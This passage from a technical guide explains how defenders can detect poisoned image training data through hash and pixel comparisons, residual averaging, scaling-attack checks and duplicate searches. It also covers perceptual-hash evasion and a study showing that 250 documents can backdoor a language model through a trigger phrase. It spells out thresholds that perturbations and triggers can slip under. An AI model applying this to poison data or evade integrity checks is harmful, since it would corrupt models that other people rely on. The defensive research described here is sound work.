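| Every value up or down by 8 | 8 | 100% | 64 | 30.07 dB |
| Every value up or down by 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 48.13 dB |
| One pixel's blue value lowered from 200 to 0 | 200 | 0.1% | 13.0 | 37.0 dB |

The defender needs all three measures. The single-pixel backdoor of Alberti and colleagues has a lower mean squared error than a faint pattern over the whole picture, although its largest difference is 25 times as big.

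Pixel comparison is much slower than hashing. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, timed twelve decoders on four cloud machines. With eight processes running, the Pillow library decoded 16 to 34 twelve-megapixel photographs a second, depending on the machine. Comparing a million such photographs with their references means decoding two million files, which would take one machine 16 to 34 hours. It makes sense to hash everything first and decode only the files whose hashes differ.

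### Combining the hash and pixel results

The two checks together can give four results:

| Hashes | Pixels | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Nobody has changed the file since the defender made the reference |
| Differ | Match | Someone edited the metadata, or saved a PNG again with different lossless compression |
| Match | Differ | Two programs decoded the same file differently, or someone tampered with the decoding or resizing code |
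| Differ | Differ | Poisoning, a swapped picture, resizing, or new lossy compression |

Files with different hashes but matching pixels are mostly harmless. One exception is a photograph whose orientation tag, which cameras write into the metadata, has been changed. Some software rotates the picture to follow the tag and some ignores it, so the change can alter the training image while the stored pixels stay the same. The defender should therefore apply the metadata as the training program does before comparing the pixels.

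If the defender decodes both copies with the same software, files with matching hashes give identical pixels. The pixels can differ despite matching hashes when the defender compares the arrays that the training program uses with arrays made earlier on a trusted machine. This comparison can catch an intruder who altered the training program's decoder but left the image files alone. It requires a separate, clean installation of the decoder, because a tampered decoder would distort both versions in the same way.

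### Why one file can decode to different pixels

Most differences between decoders' outputs arise without tampering, usually with JPEG files. A JPEG encoder separates a picture into a brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually keeps only one value per colour channel for each two-by-two block of pixels. It then divides each channel into eight-by-eight blocks of values, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of those waves. The decoder reverses these steps and fills in the missing colour values, and the JPEG standard leaves some freedom in how it does so.

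In *Know Your Library* (2022), Beneš, Hofer and Böhme measured the effect of this freedom by decoding 1,000 colour and 1,000 greyscale photographs with every version since 1998 of libjpeg, the standard open-source JPEG library, and one version of its faster offshoot, libjpeg-turbo. At the default settings, the versions fell into three groups that produced different colour pixels, and other settings produced up to six groups. The greyscale pictures were identical across versions at the default settings, so the main cause was how the versions fill in missing colour. The differences are small. According to *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation*, they can be about as large as those from switching between libjpeg's fast and accurate ways of calculating the waves.

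A team can change its decoder without noticing. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* reports that the machine-learning framework TensorFlow defaults to a fast decoding calculation on some systems and an accurate one on others. Two colleagues running the same program on different computers could get different pixels from the same file. *SysNoise* (2023) found that OpenCV, Pillow and the video tool FFmpeg also decode the same file to different values, and that a model loses accuracy when its users decode pictures with a different tool from the one used in training. Some hardware decoders add further differences because they output 12 bits per pixel, half as many as ordinary colour images have.

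Teams also have a good reason to switch decoders, since the fastest ones that Iglovikov and Kosarevsky tested ran about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow on a mixture of camera originals and copies from social media. However, one of the twelve decoders they tested could not read any of 276 slightly malformed JPEGs from WhatsApp, which the other eleven could read. A comparison program should report files it cannot decode as failures, because skipping them would leave them unchecked.

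The defender can avoid most of these problems by recording the decoder's name, version and settings with the reference copy and using the same decoder version and settings for every comparison.

### When any difference is a warning

Under the strict rule in the first version of Zahálka's paper, a dataset "has likely been poisoned" if pixel comparison finds any differences. This is sensible for lossless files such as PNGs, because copying, renaming or recompressing them leaves every pixel value unchanged. Even a change of 1 in a single value therefore needs an explanation. The rule catches faint perturbations, single-pixel triggers and changes to only the least significant bits.

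A strict rule that flags any pixel difference stops working once somebody saves the pictures as JPEGs. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) describes a test of libjpeg with settings that should lose nothing in theory, including the highest quality. The pictures still changed slightly because the software rounds numbers. If a team re-saves 50,000 photographs as JPEGs, the rule will probably flag nearly all of them, so the flags won't help the team find a few hundred poisoned ones.

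A comparison that ignores small differences can miss the pattern that Trainwreck adds, because that pattern is also small. A perturbation with ε = 8 has a mean squared error of at most 64, so its PSNR cannot fall below 30.07 dB. Lossy compression of ordinary photographs typically gives a PSNR between 30 and 50 dB. A defender who accepts everything above 30 dB so that normal re-encoding passes will therefore also accept every perturbation with ε = 8.

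A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. When an encoder rounds a wave's strength to the nearest multiple of q, the average squared error is about q²/12 if the errors are spread evenly. Averaging this over the 64 waves in JPEG's standard brightness table at quality 75, a common setting, gives a mean squared error of about 95, or 28 dB. Only a very detailed picture would lose that much, because most of the fine waves in an ordinary photograph are weak, and rounding them to zero adds little error. At quality 100, where q is 1 for every wave, the same method gives about 59 dB for a greyscale picture, so a tolerance of 50 dB would be possible.

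Tightening the tolerance has a limited effect. At 35 dB, the attacker can still change every value by 4. A small but strong trigger would also pass, since changing nine pixels by 200 in a 224 by 224 picture gives a PSNR of 39.6 dB. A separate limit on the largest difference would stop this trigger, but JPEG compression can itself cause large differences next to sharp edges, so that limit can't be very strict either.

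Repeating the re-encoding is better than allowing for the pixel differences it causes. If a colleague saved the dataset at JPEG quality 75 last month, the defender can save the reference images in the same way and require an exact match. This works only with the same encoder version. Beneš and colleagues compressed 1,000 colour photographs with libjpeg 6b and 9e, and 995 came out different, although in a typical picture only about 0.5 per cent of the stored frequency coefficients differed. If nobody recorded how the current files were made, an exact match may be impossible, in which case the defender has to look for patterns across many images.

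### Averaging residuals over a class

An intruder who perturbs JPEG photographs usually has to save them again, so each residual contains compression noise as well as the pattern. In one picture, noise of 6 grey levels can easily hide a pattern of 8. Averaging the residuals of thousands of pictures would largely cancel the noise, which goes up about as often as down, but would preserve a universal perturbation, which pushes each pixel in the same direction every time. Zahálka does not propose this averaging, but we can estimate what it could achieve with simple statistics.

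Take one pixel position in a class of n images, and write the residual of image i as

rᵢ = bᵢδ + eᵢ.

Here bᵢ is 1 if the attacker altered the image and 0 if not, δ is the pattern's value at that position, and eᵢ is noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the attacker altered a share π of the images, then

expected mean residual = πδ, with a standard error of σ/√n.

The standard error is the typical amount by which leftover noise shifts the mean. For a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 training images, with σ = 6, δ = 8 and π = 0.25, the mean residual is 0.25 × 8 = 2 and the standard error is 6/√5000 ≈ 0.085. A defender who estimates the standard error from the spread of the residuals gets about 0.1, because the altered images add to the spread. Either way, the mean residual is roughly twenty times the standard error.

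Suppose the defender takes notice of any mean more than three standard errors from zero. The smallest detectable poison rate is then

π = 3σ / (δ√n) = 18 / (8 × 70.7) ≈ 0.032,

or about 160 of the 5,000 images. The table gives the result for other group sizes.

| Images averaged | Standard error, in grey levels | Poison rate at which the mean reaches three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Out of reach |
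| 25 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 22.5% |
| 500 (one CIFAR-100 class) | 0.27 | 10% |
| 5,000 (one CIFAR-10 class) | 0.085 | 3.2% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so about 8 of the means would exceed three standard errors by chance in a clean class. If the attacker had added or subtracted 8 at every position in 3.2 per cent of the images, roughly half of the means would exceed that limit. The defender should therefore count how many positions exceed it before raising an alarm.

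The single-pixel backdoor is an exception. It always sets the blue value at one position to zero, so every change lowers the value. If the average blue value there were 100 and the attacker had altered a tenth of the images in the class, the mean residual would be about −10, more than a hundred times the leftover noise.

### Where averaging fails

The calculation assumes that the attacker added the same pattern at the same position in each altered picture, and that the noise averages zero and is unrelated from one picture to the next. The limits of the pixel range weaken the pattern somewhat in very bright and very dark areas.

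Sample-wise perturbations violate the assumption that images share a pattern. If each image has its own unrelated pattern, the patterns cancel in the average, just as the noise does. An attacker can also use several patterns per class. With 100 unrelated patterns, each applied to an equal share of the images, the mean residual in the CIFAR-10 example falls from 2 to about 2/√100 = 0.2, which is less than three standard errors.

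A linear classifier might still find many sample-wise perturbations. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* subtracted the clean CIFAR-10 images from the perturbed ones and trained a linear model to predict each image's class from the residual alone. Accuracy was about 100 per cent for nearly every kind of perturbation tested, most of them sample-wise. The exception was a method that generates a separate pattern for each image by a mathematical rule, for which accuracy was 39.58 per cent. Ordinary re-encoding should leave much less information about the class in the residuals. A defender should test the model on residuals held out from training, since a model with this many parameters can partly memorise noise.

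Harmless software differences can also produce a pattern. For example, an encoder or decoder might make one colour in the current images half a grey level brighter on average. That is almost six times the standard error in the CIFAR-10 example, so after averaging, the shift would look like a universal perturbation. The defender can test this explanation by passing clean reference images through the suspected software and averaging the results. Comparing classes also helps, because a software bias tends to be similar in all of them, while Trainwreck uses a different pattern for each. The comparison isn't conclusive, since compression errors depend partly on the picture and may differ between photographs of ships and dogs.

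### Evidence from image watermarks

Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, used averaging to attack ten image watermarks, faint patterns that companies add to images to show where they came from. They estimated the watermark by averaging up to 5,000 marked images and subtracting the average of the clean versions, which is the same calculation as averaging the residuals. They then subtracted this estimate from other marked images to see whether the watermark's detector still recognised them.

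The attack worked on five watermarks that add nearly the same pattern to every picture. For one of them, RAWatermark, the detector's score fell to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With more than 50 pairs of marked and clean images, subtracting the estimated pattern left almost no visible traces of all but one watermark. Without the matching originals, Yang and colleagues had to average more than 100 images to remove most traces.

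The attack failed on watermarks that adapt to each picture, and their detectors stayed more than 95 per cent accurate. For one of these watermarks, the average shrank towards zero as more images were included, as expected for perturbations that differ from image to image. For another, the average had a greenish tint, so averaging can reveal a systematic bias without recovering the full change to each image.

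Mixing patterns also weakened the attack. The researchers could fool the detector for the Tree-Ring watermark when all the images carried one pattern, lowering its score to below 0.2. With three patterns in the collection, the score after the attack was above 0.7.

These results support the principle of averaging but not the figure of 3.2 per cent. Every image in the main experiments carried a watermark, which corresponds to a poison rate of 1, and the researchers were trying to remove a known kind of pattern rather than detect whether one existed.

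Subtracting the originals matters even more when only a few images are poisoned. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* also averaged perturbed images without subtracting the originals. The class-wise patterns were visible in the averages but blurred by the content of the pictures, even though every image in the class was perturbed.

### Comparing images at the model's input size

An exact comparison at full size detects an image-scaling attack, but a comparison with a tolerance may miss it. Suppose an attacker wants to change every value in a training image of 32 by 32 pixels by 8. The stored picture is 256 by 256 pixels, and the training program shrinks it with a method that uses only four of every 64 pixels. The attacker changes only those four, each by 8. At full size, the mean squared error is 64 × 4/64 = 4, which gives a PSNR of 42.1 dB, about what ordinary compression produces.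 After shrinking, the mean squared error is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB.

The attacker sometimes needs to change even fewer pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* notes that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect pick single pixels when the stored picture is an odd number of times larger than the model's input. If the picture is nine times larger in each direction, one pixel in 81 determines the result, and the same poison scores 49.2 dB at full size.

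The defender should therefore pass both versions through the training program's own resizing step, with random cropping and flipping switched off, and subtract them again at that size. Resizing also makes all the photographs the same size, which averaging requires. If the resizing method blends all the pixels in each block, it reduces compression noise. For example, when the program averages blocks of 64 pixels, independent noise of 6 grey levels shrinks to 6/√64 = 0.75, while a smooth pattern of 8 grey levels keeps its strength.

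Comparing only at the smaller size would be a mistake, because blending can erase a fine-grained pattern that is still in the stored file. The current model would not receive the pattern, but a later model could if the team changed the input size or the resizing method.

Without a reference copy, scaling attacks are harder to find. Quiring and Rieck tested two methods that shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the starting picture. One compares how often each brightness value occurs, and the other compares how far from the centre of the picture each value tends to lie. Both failed to detect a small hidden backdoor trigger because it changed too little of the picture to affect either measure. Subtracting a reference copy from the picture at the model's input size would show the trigger as a small block of large differences.

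Later methods do better by looking for traces of the attack. The attacker changes pixels at regular intervals, which adds peaks at predictable places in the picture's frequency spectrum, a chart of the wave patterns that make up the picture. For a picture that shrinks from 256 to 32 pixels a side, the peaks lie at multiples of 32 steps from the centre of the chart. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* reports tests in which checking these places exposed every attack that replaced the whole picture and 90 per cent of those that hid a small trigger. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it. Methods that examine the pixels directly caught at least three-quarters of the small triggers and worked even against attackers who knew about the methods, so the paper recommends using both kinds of method together.

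## Finding duplicate images within a dataset

Large datasets often contain the same photograph more than once. A defender without a reference copy can use these duplicates as a partial substitute, because an intruder who alters one may leave another unchanged.

Suppose the three-pixel cat from the earlier examples appears twice in a dataset. One instance is clean, with the values 120, 64, 200. The other carries the universal perturbation, which makes it 128, 56, 203. The defender doesn't know that anyone has altered either of them, and first has to find the pair. Four methods are in common use:

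| Method | Changes it ignores | Typical errors | Does it pair the two cats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | File name, folder and label | Misses re-saved copies | No |
| Hash of decoded pixels | The same, plus metadata and lossless compression | Misses copies with any change in pixel values | No |
| Perceptual hash | The same, plus resizing, lossy compression and small changes in brightness | Misses cropped copies and matches some unrelated pictures | Usually |
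| Distance between learned features | The same, plus moderate cropping and colour changes | Matches different photographs of similar things | Often, unless the pattern also disturbs the features |

### How each search works

To search by file hash, the defender hashes every file, sorts the hashes and looks for repeats. Sorting avoids comparing every pair of files, so reading the data once takes most of the time.

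To find duplicates by their pixels, the defender decodes each file into an array of pixel values and hashes the array together with its width, height and colour format. Decoding takes much longer than hashing, but the defender decodes each image only once, so the search takes about half as long as comparing every image with a reference copy.

The choice of hash function matters if the defender deletes duplicates automatically. DataEval's *Data Integrity*, part of the documentation for a dataset-checking library, describes a search for exact copies with xxHash, a fast hash function, and states that images with matching hashes are identical. This is nearly true if no one has tampered with the images. With the common 64-bit version, the chance of even one accidental match among two billion different images is about one in ten. But xxHash is not cryptographic, so an attacker could construct a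 poisoned image with the same hash as a clean one. Using SHA-256 avoids this problem.

A perceptual hash records the rough layout of light and dark. One simple kind, the difference hash or dHash, works as follows:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it to 9 cells across and 8 down.
2. Compare each cell with its right-hand neighbour, and write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if not. This gives 64 bits.
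3. Count the bits that differ between two pictures.
4. Treat the pictures as near-duplicates if the count is at or below a threshold, such as 10.

Another kind, pHash, describes the shrunken picture as a sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG does, and records which of the broadest waves are stronger than the median. Cropping defeats both kinds because it moves the picture's contents into different cells. Rotated and mirrored copies need extra hashes, and DataEval offers versions that cover all eight orientations. According to *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), earlier tests found that pHash was weak on repetitive patterns and that another hash, Blockhash, was weak on plain backgrounds and smooth gradients.

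Perceptual hashes also match unrelated pictures. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, estimate how often by assuming that each of the k bits is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that two unrelated pictures differ in at most t bits is then

P = [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, t)] / 2^k.

Two random 64-bit hashes have about a 1 in 100 million chance of differing in 10 bits or fewer, and so of matching at a threshold of 10. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, which would give about 12 false matches. Two billion images form 2 × 10^18 pairs, which would give about 20 billion. Real photographs would probably give more, because many share a layout such as a bright sky above dark ground. Comparing all 2 × 10^18 pairs directly would take over 60 years at a billion comparisons a second, so large searches use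 an index that groups similar hashes and compares only within groups.

A neural network can turn each picture into a list of numbers, called learned features, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The defender measures the distance between lists and sets a threshold for counting two pictures as copies. SSCD, a network trained to recognise copies, gives pairs a similarity score. *EnTruth* (2024) reports that most unrelated pairs score between 0 and 0.2 and exact copies score 1, and it uses a common threshold of 0.7. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) used 0.5 to clean the training data of a large image generator. A lower similarity threshold finds copies that have been edited more heavily, but also produces more false matches.

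A person may have to check the results of an automated search. *Reversible Column Networks* (2022) describes a search in which a model flagged more than 10,000 suspected copies of test images. The researchers looked at them and found that only about 1,200 were duplicates.

Learned features take a lot of computation to produce, but searching them can take fairly little. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, searched about two billion images in several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. They compressed features that LAION had already calculated and looked only at each image's nearest neighbours. They found roughly 700 million duplicates, of which about 91 per cent passed a stricter comparison of the uncompressed features, leaving about 60 million in doubt.

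### Whether the perturbed copy still matches

dHash will usually pair a clean photograph with its faintly perturbed copy, because it compares the average brightness of large cells. In a 256 by 256 greyscale image, each of the 72 cells covers about 910 pixels. If the attacker adds or subtracts 8 at random at each pixel, most of the changes cancel within a cell, and its average brightness typically shifts by only 8/√910 ≈ 0.27 grey levels. A bit of the hash can therefore flip only if two neighbouring cells were almost equally bright.

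The match is less certain for small pictures and smooth patterns. In a 32 by 32 picture, a cell covers about 14 pixels and shifts by about 2 grey levels. A smooth pattern that brightens one cell by 8 and darkens the next by 8 changes the difference between them by 16, whatever the size of the picture.

The published measurements at ε = 8 use perturbations designed to change the hash, which is a harder test. Singhi and colleagues report a score of 0.0 per cent for NeuralHash, which Apple developed to detect known abuse images, and 64.8 per cent for their own DinoHash, which they trained to resist such perturbations. These figures are a rough guide, because they label the score only "performance" and DinoHash scored slightly worse against a weaker attack, with 62.0 per cent at ε = 4. The figures also don't measure how often a hash would match a picture carrying a pattern designed to mislead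 a classifier. A defender can measure this by adding such a pattern to some of their own pictures and counting the matches.

Learned features may be less reliable for finding duplicates. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) found that a single invisible pattern could move most images far enough in feature space to change their neighbours. That pattern was designed to do this, but a Trainwreck pattern is also designed to disrupt how a network represents an image, and such patterns often work on networks other than the one they were made for. It therefore makes sense to use both a perceptual hash and learned features.

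### How often datasets repeat images

This approach depends on the dataset containing enough duplicates. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used learned features to find the nearest training image to each CIFAR test image, then inspected the pairs by hand. They found 286 CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training set, and 39 duplicates within the test set. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 891 and 104. Most were near-duplicates, from the same photograph but with different colours, position or scale, and none of those in CIFAR-10 were exact copies. The counts depend on how a duplicate is defined, and Barz and Denzler mention an earlier count of 8 per cent for CIFAR-10, more than twice theirs.

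For larger datasets, *Déjà Vu* (2018) counted repeats within ImageNet and within Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR came. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) looked for copies of ImageNet's validation images in two training sets, one of them JFT-300M, which has 300 million images.

| Images searched | Where the duplicates were | Share with duplicates |
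|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-10 | 3.25% |
| CIFAR-100 test images | CIFAR-100 | 10% |
| ImageNet validation images | ImageNet training set | 1.8% |
| ImageNet validation images | JFT-300M | 11% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Same dataset | 1% |
| ImageNet, about 22,000 classes | Same dataset | 10.4% |
| Tiny Images | Same dataset | 9.5% |
| LAION-2B | Same dataset | About a third |

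The estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B, mentioned earlier, probably comes from Webster and colleagues. They searched only the English part of the list, so the share of duplicates there is much higher than 12 per cent.

Many repeated images in web collections are of little use to a defender. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures among 8 million LAION images, some 45,000 pictures in all. The largest groups can be junk. In the larger version of ImageNet, the largest groups were error images that photo sites had returned in place of missing pictures. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that one address, which led to a blank white picture, appeared 27,162 times in LAION-2B's English list.

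### What a perturbed pair reveals

Once the defender has found the two cat images, subtracting the first from the second gives +8, −8, +3, and subtracting in the other order reverses the signs. The defender can't tell from the pair which image is the original, because either could be the other with a faint pattern added. The difference might also have nothing to do with poisoning, for example if one website had sharpened the picture.

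Many pairs with the same residual are much stronger evidence. Ordinary re-saving would rarely change different photographs by the same 3,072 values. The defender should still check where the pictures came from, because a website that adds a logo or brightens every picture would also produce a recurring residual.

The defender can average these residuals as with a reference copy, but should first choose one residual and reverse the sign of any that point the opposite way. The altered picture comes first in some pairs and second in others, so about half the residuals have the opposite sign and would otherwise cancel the rest.

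The recurring pattern can then help to identify the clean copies. Write xⱼ for the value at position j in a picture, after subtracting the picture's average value, and δⱼ for the pattern at that position. The defender calculates a score for every copy:

s(x) = x₁δ₁ + x₂δ₂ + x₃δ₃ + …

If the pattern is unrelated to what the photographs show, clean copies should score close to zero on average. Adding the pattern moves the score away from zero by about δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + …, so the group of copies with the average nearer zero is probably the clean one. This reasoning applies to group averages, and individual pictures can be exceptions.

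All of this requires pairs in which the intruder altered exactly one copy. If the intruder alters images at random at a poison rate π, the expected share of duplicate pairs that meet this condition is 2π(1 − π). Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within the CIFAR-10 training set, but if training images repeat each other as often as they repeat test images, about 1,430 of the 50,000 have a duplicate, which makes roughly 715 pairs.

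| Poison rate π | Share of pairs with one altered copy | Expected number out of 715 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 68 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 268 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 358 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 229 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

At a poisoning rate of 1, where Trainwreck does the most damage, both cat images receive the same class pattern, so it disappears when the defender subtracts one image from the other. At a rate of 0.25, there would be about 27 useful pairs per class. CIFAR-10 seems to contain only near-duplicates, and with so few pairs, their differences in colour and position could easily hide a pattern of 8 grey levels. The method is more likely to work on a web collection with many exact copies.

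Duplicates can also reveal tampering that doesn't perturb any images. If someone has replaced the pictures of black cats with extra copies of the pictures of white cats, a file-hash search finds the copies at once. If two identical pictures have different labels, at least one label may be wrong, though such mismatches often happen by accident. *Déjà Vu* found one photograph of a flower under 72 different labels in ImageNet.

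### When deduplication removes poison, and when it keeps it

Teams usually look for duplicates to delete them, which is called deduplication. This weakens attacks that depend on repeating the same poisoned image. In Carlini and colleagues' test on LAION-400M, for example, 1,000 captions were paired with one picture, so keeping only one copy would have left a single poisoned entry.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) measured this effect on a system that answers questions by looking up pictures and text in a collection. The system does not train on the collection, so the result is only a guide to the effect in training. When the attacker used identical pictures for each target question, deleting SHA-256 duplicates cut the poison's retrieval success rate from 1.00 to 0.33. The success rate for producing the attacker's answer fell from 0.98 to 0.54, so even a single poisoned copy often worked. When the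 attacker perturbed each picture separately, deduplication had no effect, because no two files were identical.

Deduplication also misses a universal perturbation added to different photographs, because the photographs remain different even though they share the same pattern. A duplicate search would not match a perturbed photograph of a cat with a perturbed photograph of a ship. Deduplication affects these images only where the dataset also contains another copy of the same photograph.

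Deduplication may then keep the altered copy and discard the clean one. Webster and colleagues' algorithm goes through the dataset in order and groups later copies under the earliest. If the perturbed cat comes first, a team that keeps the earliest picture in each group discards the clean one. Choosing at random is no better on average. If an intruder has altered a quarter of all images at random, a quarter of the remaining pictures will still be altered, and the pairs that could have exposed the pattern will be gone. If the team keeps the sharpest or largest copy, an attacker who contributes pictures can easily get theirs chosen by making them sharper or larger.

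Another rule, which *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls "delete-all", removes every image in a group. It would remove both cats, but it would also remove a clean photograph if someone else added a near-copy of it, which an attacker could do deliberately.

The defender should therefore compare the pixels within each group before deleting anything, and keep a list of the groups and the discarded files. If a problem appears later, one of the discarded files may be the only clean copy.

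### How duplicates affect accuracy

Duplicates matter even when nobody has altered them. In *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) added duplicate images, chosen at random from all classes, to CIFAR-10. They trained one classifier in the standard way and another with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

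| Duplication rate | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.72 | 41.16 |
| 30% | 74.12 | 27.39 |
| 60% | 75.11 | 20.90 |

The duplicates helped the standard classifier slightly, with little or no further gain above 60 per cent. They halved the accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier without making it more resistant to perturbations. A defender who uses adversarial training against faint patterns may therefore have more reason to remove duplicates first.

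The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even without duplicates, both classifiers were weak compared with an ordinary ResNet-18, which reaches about 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The standard classifier's small gain may have come from extra training steps, if the number of passes stayed the same when the dataset grew. Aghabagherloo and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as a toy example. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), a study of face recognition, uses a better control. It compares removing duplicates with removing the same number of images at random, which separates the effect of repetition from that of dataset size.

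Uneven duplication can also do harm under standard training. In a test on artificial data with two classes, Aghabagherloo and colleagues drew 70 per cent of the duplicates from one class. At a duplication rate of 40 per cent, accuracy rose from 67 to 83 per cent on that class but fell from 85 to 61 per cent on the other, and overall accuracy fell from 76 to 72 per cent. An attacker could in principle skew a classifier this way using only genuine, correctly labelled pictures, though a duplicate search would expose the attack.

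### Perceptual hashes as an integrity check

A curator might publish perceptual hashes instead of SHA-256 hashes, as COYO-700M's curators do. Carlini and colleagues accept that this would keep more data, but argue that it "would not meaningfully prevent" their attacks.

A hash that matches a clean picture of a cat with a perturbed copy is useful for finding duplicates, but an integrity check that used the same hash would accept the poisoned copy.

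Most research on the security of perceptual hashes concerns evasion, in which someone alters a known picture so that its hash no longer matches. Evasion can hide a perturbed copy from a defender searching for duplicates, whereas in an integrity check it only makes the user reject a picture. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural-network hashes. Attackers with full knowledge of the hash evaded it 98.6 per cent of the time on average, and attackers without access to its inner workings did so 20.6 per cent of the time.

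*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) is more optimistic, concluding that NeuralHash and Meta's PDQ are robust against attackers who can make only a limited number of queries and must not visibly spoil the picture. At one setting, success rates against Microsoft's PhotoDNA ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the attack. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they assume attackers with different knowledge. The pessimistic figure is more relevant to a public dataset, because users need the hash function to check their downloads, so attackers can get it too.

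Carlini and colleagues' objection concerns a different attack, in which a poisoned picture matches the hash of a clean one. According to Singhi and colleagues, other researchers have produced such matches against NeuralHash. Singhi and colleagues protect their own system partly by encrypting the stored hashes, so that an attacker doesn't know which hash to match. A curator who publishes hashes for everyone to check cannot hide them this way.

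Newer designs make evasion harder. Sun and colleagues' defence adds random noise to both pictures many times, compares them each time, and takes the majority result. It also makes a small change to each reference picture before publication, so that later copies are harder to disguise. Together these measures cut attackers' average success rate from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent when they have full knowledge, and from 20.6 to 1.3 per cent when they don't. The defence also guarantees that no perturbation smaller than about 0.3 can break a match, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a full pattern at ε = 8 on a 224 by 224 colour picture has a size of about 12, or 40 times that limit.

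The defence has drawbacks. With it, one of the eight hashes missed 23.6 per cent of copies with ordinary edits such as cropping, up from 0.5 per cent without it. Another hash matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without the defence, so it would approve any replacement. The curator of a list of web addresses also can't alter pictures on other people's websites before publication. Sun and colleagues did not test attacks that deliberately make a different picture match.

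*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) proposes hashes that show whether the total pixel difference between two pictures is below a set limit. To evade a match, an attacker has to add enough noise to damage the picture visibly. As an integrity check, though, these hashes have the same weakness as comparing pixels with a tolerance, because both can accept faint perturbations along with ordinary compression.

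A perceptual hash can still catch a careless attacker who buys an expired domain and serves an unrelated picture.

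## Data that was poisoned before the reference copy was made

All the checks so far except the duplicate search compare the current data with an earlier version. If somebody perturbed a picture before the defender stored that version, the hashes match and the pixel comparison gives zero, as with the three-pixel cat. A matching hash proves only that a file is unchanged, and comparing extra copies doesn't help if they are all poisoned. If a colleague later replaces the poisoned picture with a clean one, the next check will find a mismatch, and a defender who trusts the reference will even put the poisoned picture back.

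An attacker can poison a reference copy without breaking into any system, for example by perturbing photographs before publishing them or by editing a web page shortly before a curator copies it (frontrunning).

### Poison in published collections

A dataset can even contain a backdoor that nobody planted. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a search of Conceptual Captions, the 2018 list of captioned pictures. The researchers trained a CLIP model, which matches pictures with captions, on such data and used its learned features to rank the pictures by how much each one stood out. The outliers included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing photographs. The researchers also found a picture of a birthday cake that they suspect acts as a natural trigger, and they recovered a trigger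 pattern for it from their own model and from one released by the OpenCLIP project. These patterns suggest a backdoor but do not prove one. If someone hashed their own download, the cake and the placeholders would pass every later check against those hashes.

Text collections are at least as exposed. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a language model's training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an implausible amount of writing for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document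 began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned to associate the phrase with random tokens would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Similarly, in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, using 100 times as many clean examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

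A curator is very unlikely to find any of the 250 poisoned documents by sampling. If clean documents are as long on average as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 620 chance of including a poisoned one.

Gibberish is a fairly simple behaviour to teach, though. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A different backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training the affected model on clean text.

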